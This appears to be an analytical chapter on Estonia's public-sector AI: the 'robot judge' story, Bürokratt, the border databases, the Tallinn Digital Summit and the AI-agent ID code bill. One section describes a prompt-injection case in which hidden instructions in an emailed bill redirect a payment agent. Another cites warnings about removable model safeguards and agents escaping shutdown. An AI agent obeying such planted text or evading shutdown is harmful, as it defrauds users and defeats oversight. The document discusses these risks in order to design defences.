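On 25 March 2019 *Wired* reported that the justice ministry had asked Estonia's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for disputes worth less than €7,000. The parties would upload their documents, the software would decide, and a human judge would hear any appeal. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the story for years, sometimes as if an Estonian court already had such a system. The phrase had clearly caught on by January 2023, when Härmand, a judge at Harju County Court, got 58.9 million search results for "robot judge". Such counts are very rough, and a second search two months later gave 36.5 million.

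The Estonian Ministry of Justice published a correction almost three years after the *Wired* article. *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (16 February 2022) called the article misleading and said there had been no such project "or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector. The statement does not explain how *Wired* came to its account, and the ministry might also have denied a real project that embarrassed it. But the taskforce's report, published two months after the article, supports the denial. Its examples of kratts include no court system, and it describes all the kratts then in use as aids to human decisions.

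The ministry did want to automate procedural steps and to replace case files with structured data. It also had two machine-learning projects under way, to transcribe hearings and to remove names from published judgments. Its main example of a procedure that could become fully automatic was the payment order, a quick way to collect an undisputed debt. A creditor states the claim, and the court notifies the debtor. If the debtor does not object in time, the court issues an order that a bailiff can enforce. If the debtor objects, the quick procedure ends and the creditor can take the dispute to a judge.

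The court does not have to decide who is telling the truth, so most of the work is checking forms and deadlines. County courts received 45,566 applications for payment orders and 33,658 other civil matters in 2020, according to the courts' yearbook as cited in NJORD Law's *Artificial intelligence as part of the court proceedings*. They had 152 judges in early 2021. Liisi Jürgen, the lawyer who wrote the article, thought automation might be a better response to this workload than the ministry's plan to raise court fees.

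Härmand describes the procedure as semi-automatic since 2006. In 2022 the software tracked deadlines and produced and sent all the documents, while court officials in a single department ran the process. Full automation was planned but not yet in place. The ministry said staff had to check some things by hand, such as debtors' addresses. The address check may be the most important one in the procedure, because a debtor who never receives the notice cannot object to it.

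### Bürokratt

The taskforce's report also contained the first outline of Bürokratt. People would deal with the state through one interface, in Estonian, while several kratts worked together behind it. Eventually each person would have an assistant that handled official business automatically, within limits the person set. By 2020 the government envisioned people using all public services by voice, in a single session.

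Developers built and tested a first version of Bürokratt in 2020 and 2021, and it launched in 2022, according to França's University of Tartu master's thesis, *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces* (2026). From 2023 it grew into a network of chatbots on agencies' websites. The government chose a network over a single chatbot partly for legal reasons. The bias auditors explain that data must stay with the agency that collected them, so the ministries could not lawfully build a central hub to search everything. The taskforce had also pointed out that if one assistant in a network breaks, the others keep working.

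Someone might type into the tax authority's chat window that their passport has expired. In the full design, a classifier labels this as a question about identity documents and sends it to the Police and Border Guard Board's assistant. That assistant searches the board's own texts for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent an answer, and the board can correct a wrong answer by correcting the text it came from. The model can still misread a passage, or the search can return one that is out of date. If the assistant can't resolve the question, it passes the conversation to a member of staff.

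Agencies have not adopted all of this at the same pace. The bias auditors describe bots that mostly use an older approach, matching each question to an answer prepared in advance. França reports that the roadmap for the end of 2025 included both the language model with retrieval and a central classifier through which the assistants could communicate securely. In slides from September, Liutkevicius (2025) presents retrieval as the current method and access to the whole network through one channel as still to come.

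The slides divide government assistants into four levels, from lowest to highest: an agency chatbot, an assistant for a whole field, an assistant that provides services without using sensitive data, and a personal assistant. The taskforce had imagined the fourth level in 2019, but in 2025 Estonia was at the first. The woman applying for a benefit could ask Bürokratt about the rules, but she would still have to fill in the form herself. RIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2026, likewise describes only help with finding information about public services. RIA is developing rules and technology for more autonomous assistants in a separate project, Aruait.

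By May 2025 the state had spent over €6 million on Bürokratt and ten public bodies were using it, according to Riigikontroll. That is more than €600,000 per body, though the average will fall if others join, because they share the same software. It was also the most widely used AI system built in Estonia's public sector. The number of agencies using it is a poor guide to quality, because RIA supplies the software but each agency is responsible for its own bot, and the answers depend heavily on how much work the agency puts into training it.

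The bias auditors found that Bürokratt sometimes misunderstands dialect, slang and spoken commands, but concluded that this does not lead to biased output. That seems too generous, because if people who speak a dialect get worse answers than people who write standard Estonian, the service treats them unequally even if no single answer is prejudiced. The auditors also describe the target group as everyone in Estonia who can communicate in Estonian. More than a quarter of the population speaks Russian as a mother tongue, and some of these people would struggle to use Bürokratt.

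In November 2026 the justice and digital ministry published ratings of popular AI applications. It advised everyone in Estonia against using three of them and put Bürokratt, along with ChatGPT and Claude, on a "yellow" list of tools to use with caution (Деловые ведомости, *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку*, 2026). The ministry also leads the state's AI policy, so the rating suggests that it did not exempt the government's own software.

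França concludes that Bürokratt's democratic legitimacy is strong in its links to elected politicians and ministries but weak in its links to citizens. Official documents present people as users who benefit from better services, and hardly ever as people who could influence the system or contest what it does. França studied public documents from 2020 to 2025, so the thesis is better evidence of how the state describes Bürokratt than of what happens when someone complains. The stakes are fairly low for now, since a person who gets a poor answer can read the agency's website or call, but they would be much higher for an assistant that files applications.

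In a small step towards openness, the ministry asked agencies to complete a form by 14 February 2025 on each algorithm already in use, for publication on its website. RIA has one for Bürokratt, titled *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade*. Each form should take no more than an hour to fill in. People can learn from such a short form that a system exists and what it is for, but it does not give them a say in how the system works.

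### The border databases

AI affects people more directly at the border. Tallinn Airport has had automatic gates since 2020. Each gate reads the passport, compares the traveller's face or fingerprints with the data on the passport's chip, searches several databases, and opens or stays closed according to fixed rules. Travellers who use a wheelchair or have a pram must go to an officer instead.

eu-LISA, the EU's border-database agency, started work in Tallinn in December 2012. Its management and planning are in the city, but the central systems run in Strasbourg, with a backup site in Austria. They include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, the Visa Information System, and Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. The newest large one, the Entry/Exit System, began operating on 12 October 2025. It replaces passport stamps for non-EU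 citizens on short stays, and countries had until 10 April 2026 to introduce it at all their border crossings.

On a first visit, the system records a traveller's face and, if the person needs no visa, four fingerprints. Software converts each image into a template, a set of numbers that describes its distinctive features. On the next visit, it makes a one-to-one comparison between a new template and the one on file, and accepts the match if the two are similar enough. If the border guard cannot find a file under the person's name and passport, the software can search all the templates, which is much more prone to error. If the chance of a false match were one in ten million for each comparison, a search of 50 million files would produce five false matches on average. An officer has to rule these out, and the traveller may have to wait.

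Face matching of this kind relies on machine learning. ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, was due to start in late 2026 and would add automated risk screening. It would compare an applicant's details, including age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation, with risk indicators that officials have defined. An official must review any hit before an application can be refused.

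The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives AI components of these databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027. People could therefore pass through these systems for years before the Act's full requirements apply.

The main objection to the databases is that they give police access to information collected for border control. In 2018 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that connecting them would be a "point of no return". Police may search the Entry/Exit System only in cases of terrorism or other serious crime, and normally need approval first. eu-LISA runs the technology, while national authorities enter the data and decide whom to admit. These rules limit how officials may use the data, but the objection remains that the EU stores the fingerprints and faces of millions of people who are not suspected of any wrongdoing.

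## The Tallinn Digital Summit and the plan to register AI agents, 2017 to 2026

In September 2017 the heads of state and government of the EU's 28 member states met in Tallinn to discuss digital policy. Estonia then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, and the meeting became the first Tallinn Digital Summit. Later editions have been conferences hosted by Estonia's prime minister. The International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, organises them with the ministries responsible for foreign affairs, the economy, and justice and digital affairs.

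| Edition | Main subject |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | The digital future of the EU |
| October 2018 | AI and the free movement of data |
| September 2019 | Benefits and risks of AI |
| September 2021 | Trusted connectivity |
| October 2022 | Trusted connectivity through partnerships |
| September 2023 | Democracy and technology |
| November 2024 | Digital security |
| October 2025 | Secure and resilient AI |
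| November 2026 | AI agents |

The Summit covered AI early on, but its next four editions were about other subjects. The label "trusted connectivity" covered open investment in infrastructure, geopolitical stability and economic growth.

The 2024 summit had guests from more than 60 countries, and the 2025 summit had over 1,000 delegates and 56 sessions. The 2025 summit was invitation-only and had EU funding, and its organisers planned for 200 VIPs and 1,000 others (Tallinn Digital Summit). The speakers included ministers, officials from bodies such as the OECD, and executives from Mistral AI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Meta and Google, some of which sell AI to the governments in the audience.

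The organisers' history of the Summit mentions no commitment from any edition that later became policy. The closest example is from 2017, when the leaders stressed that they should keep digital topics on their agendas. At the 2025 edition, Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former chief information officer, and Manuel Kilian, who runs a government-technology centre in Berlin, presented a paper on how AI agents could change twelve functions of government, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*. A year later the organisers made agents the theme and wrote that Estonia was already building an "agentic state" (Tallinn Digital Summit's *How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?*). The Summit seems to have taken its vocabulary from the paper, which is much less than adopting a policy. Ministers also meet privately at the Summit, and any effect of those meetings is hard to trace.

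### The arguments in November 2026

The ninth Summit, on 5 and 6 November 2026, opened with a folk tale about keeping hold of one end of a rope. Participants including Prime Minister Kristen Michal and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed how to keep control of AI systems (ComplexDiscovery).

Members of one panel disagreed about whether testing can keep up with agents. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because their behaviour depends on the websites, files and other software they come across, and no test can include all of these. The amount of work to check is also growing. Participants in the last sessions discussed software that agents had rebuilt in 70 minutes. An AI model had estimated that the original represented more than 20 person-years of work. That estimate could easily be wrong, but even if it was ten times too high, nobody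 could carefully read two years' worth of programming in 70 minutes. Other software would have to do much of the checking, and people would have to decide how far to trust it.

Panellists in those sessions also disagreed about whether rules for AI should be binding and who should decide. Without binding rules, a company that tests its agents thoroughly can lose customers to one that does not. But laws take a long time to pass and to change, so a parliament could easily end up with rules written for agents that are already outdated.

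Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital minister, asked what would happen if the AI that governments rely on cost a hundred times more. The panels that followed discussed alliances, regulation and a three-week shutdown under US export controls. A hundredfold price rise seems unlikely while several companies compete, but a supplier's government can still cut off access. Estonia is exposed to both risks because its agencies use foreign commercial models and it has no large AI computing centre of its own.

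Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer some protection, because a government with a copy can keep using it when the supplier raises prices or withdraws. But in an interview with the public broadcaster ERR, published around the time of the Summit, Russell warned that within a year these models could become as dangerous as weapons in the hands of billions of people. He said users can remove the safeguards and ask for help with biological weapons (Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026)). Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so Russell suggested that manufacturers build a security lock into AI chips and make it impossible for users to remove.

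Pakosta's and Russell's worries conflict, because making it easier for Estonia to keep a capable model that no foreign company can switch off also makes it easier for everyone else. A chip lock might ease the conflict if it blocked dangerous uses but allowed ordinary ones. However, it would not affect chips already sold, and whoever controlled the lock would have a new kind of power over small countries.

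Russell also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents. He thinks it would be hard to build, because a dangerous agent must be unable to decipher or disable the shutdown code, or to escape it by copying itself. Estonia's plan for agents is far more modest and assumes that an agent's owner is willing to register it.

### Eesti.ai and the June proposal

The plan came from Eesti.ai, a national AI programme that the government launched on 27 January 2026. Its stated purpose is to offset a shrinking workforce, and it aims to double the value of people's work within ten years (ComplexDiscovery's *The Baltic Vanguard*). The Summit's organisers add a second target, to grow the economy by 50% within a decade. At least one of these figures is probably more a slogan than a forecast. If each worker produced twice as much and the economy grew by only half, the amount of work done would have to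 fall by a quarter, which is a steep decline even for an ageing country.

By June the programme's most advanced project was a set of AI courses for the public. About 1,200 people had attended 35 workshops in six cities, and the goal was 10,000 participants by the end of the year. The advisory board also heard that the Institute of the Estonian Language ranks language models on their Estonian, their knowledge of Estonian culture and their resistance to propaganda. Simpler and cheaper models often did worse in Estonian, which matters to agencies considering a cheaper chatbot.

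At the same meeting the board agreed to develop "AI ID codes", and Michal backed the idea (Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026)). The codes are meant to stop an agent in a logged-in session from being able to do everything its user can. Michal wrote that nobody should be forced to give an assistant access to "all of their rights, services, and data" (Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’*). Under the proposal, a person, company or organisation could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or spending up to a set amount. Others could check what the agent was allowed to do and what it had done.

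The government had only decided to work on the codes, but some foreign headlines presented them as if they already existed, including Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026). The government did not immediately answer Euractiv's questions about how it would carry out the plan (*Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents*).

### From the proposal to the bill

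Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, had a draft law ready by October. She had earlier run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Other institutions had 12 days to comment, and practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised the draft (Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026)). When the deadline passed, the State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved the draft, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

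The draft was also narrower than the original plan, which let people and companies register several agents each. At first, only individuals will be able to register an agent, and only one each. The government will then assess how the system works before expanding it. A small start limits the damage if the design is bad, but it leaves out companies, which have the most declarations and reports to file. It also fits poorly with the idea of limited powers, because someone with good reason to use separate agents for bank payments and flight bookings can register only one of them.

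On 12 November the cabinet approved the bill, which would amend the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). Its stated aims are to make clear whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to make agents' actions secure, controllable and traceable to a particular person. Supporters called it a bold step and critics a PR stunt (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). Parliament must still approve the bill and does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

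### An agent that may prepare a payment but not send it

Suppose a woman receives a €240 electricity bill by email. She wants her agent to prepare the payment in her online bank, and she will check and send it herself.

Today she could log in and let the agent use the session. If the bank asks for her second PIN before it sends money, the agent cannot complete the payment unless she has given it that PIN. Estonia's separate keys for logging in and signing already enforce part of what she wants. But the agent can read everything in her accounts while it works, and the bank will record the payment as if she had prepared it herself.

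Now suppose she has registered her agent and it presents its code to the bank. The bank looks up the code and finds her name. But if the code is only an identifier, like the Estonian personal code, anyone who has seen it could present it too.

| What the bank needs to know | Does the code answer it? | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent does this software claim to be? | Yes | Nothing |
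| Is it really that agent? | No | Authentication, such as a request signed with a private key that only the agent holds |
| May it prepare this payment? | No | A permission from the customer that states the action, the maximum amount and the expiry date |
| May it send the payment? | No | The same permission, and a bank system that refuses anything outside it |
| What happened, if she complains later? | Only whose code the software used | A log of the request, the permission and her own confirmation |

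With all of these in place, the agent signs its request and the bank checks the signature. The bank then checks her permission, which allows the agent to prepare payments of up to €300 until Friday but not to send them. The bank saves the draft, records that the agent made it, and asks her to confirm it with her own PIN. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends much the same sequence, in which the service checks who sent the request, what the person allowed and the service's own limits, and then gives the person a receipt.

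The hard case is a tricked agent. A fraudster might hide instructions in the electricity bill for the agent to change the account number and send the money immediately. The bank would refuse to send the money, because her permission does not cover immediate payment. But the draft would still contain the fraudster's account number, with a valid signature and log entry. The money is safe only if she notices the wrong number or the bank warns her that the name and the account do not match. Phone fraudsters already talk Estonians into entering their PINs, so her confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

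An agent may also never present a code. Loosemore warns that some agents work in the user's own browser, where they may look like ordinary customers. Registration would be optional under the October draft, and a fraudster has no reason to register. A service therefore cannot conclude that a request without a code came from a person, although distinguishing agents from people is one of the bill's main aims.

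### The critics and the minister's reply

Cybernetica, the company that helped build X-Road, sent the government 11 pages of comments on the October draft. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, said it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told ERR that registration alone does not make an agent secure, and that an agent would also need a way to authenticate itself and sign that is as strong as an ID card or Smart-ID. Ansper warned that agents with broad powers but weaker protection than people could lower the security of the whole system, because attackers would target the agent instead of the card. Estonia's data protection regulator also questioned what an entry in the register could prove.

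Vahtras replied that the codes would not give AI agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. The reply clearly addresses the fear that Estonia is about to treat software as a person, which the government had invited in June by announcing "digital identities for AI agents". It does not address Ansper's objection that a bank receiving a code, whatever it is called, still has to find out whether the right software is presenting it.

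The best defence of the bill may be that the personal code also proves nothing by itself, and Estonia made it useful by adding cards, keys and certificates. The government could do the same for agents, and a register would give everyone a common starting point. This defence works only if the government makes those additions soon. Until then, people may trust a state-issued code more than they should, and a fraudster who quotes a real one will sound more convincing.

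### Limits in the receiving service

*Kratt Nation*, a paper by an Estonian working group, argues that limits on AI agents belong in the systems that receive their actions. A bank, for example, would decide what any agent may do in its system, and the system would refuse everything else, however the agent behaved.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl 2025) gives a more general reason to prefer this. The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as an estate agent or an employee who signs contracts. Riedl examines how software engineering could solve the problems this law was made for. Most online services use a client-server design, in which one program sends requests and another accepts or rejects them. Riedl argues that this can control an AI agent more strongly than the law controls a human one. An employee who misuses the company's bank card can face consequences afterwards,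 whereas a server can block an AI agent's payment before it goes through.

The approach works even if the agent is faulty or has been hijacked, and some of it works on agents that do not identify themselves. A bank that asks every customer for a fresh confirmation before a large payment does not need to know who or what prepared the payment. The main disadvantage is that each service has to build its own checks, which takes a lot of work. Estonia's experience with the data tracker is discouraging, since few agencies have connected their databases to it. A register of agents would not avoid this work, because an agent's code has no effect in a service that does not read it.

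The choice also affects what investigators can learn when something goes wrong. The bank's log would show that the agent prepared a payment to the wrong account, but not whether the woman had typed the wrong number or the agent had obeyed the hidden text in the bill. That record, if it exists, is with the company that runs the agent. The data tracker would not help much either, because it covers only what state bodies do with her records.

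A good system would probably use both approaches. But if Estonia can build only one for now, limits in the receiving service would protect people from more of the likely failures. RIA will have to make a similar choice in Aruait, its project on more autonomous government assistants. It is better placed than the economy ministry to act on its decision, because it already runs the login and data-exchange systems that public services share.

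### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

An AI agent is not a legal person in Estonia, so it cannot owe anyone money. The 2019 taskforce took the view that existing law can hold the agent's user responsible. The user may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, though this will often depend on the contract. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia Aims to Be First to Give AI Agents Official Digital IDs*, every digital economy will soon have to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

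Under EU payment law, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the woman gave her agent both PINs and it sent the €240 to a fraudster, she could say that she had authorised only a draft, and the bank could answer that handing over the PINs was grossly negligent. A permission that she had signed and the bank had accepted would help settle the dispute by showing what she had allowed and whether the bank had gone beyond it.

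An entry in the register would show only whose agent it was. Michal said in June that it must be clear who is "ultimately responsible", but linking a code to a name does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions or when someone else uses its code. Registration could even leave careful users worse off, because it creates official evidence connecting them to whatever happens under that code, while someone who lets an unregistered agent use a browser session creates no such record.
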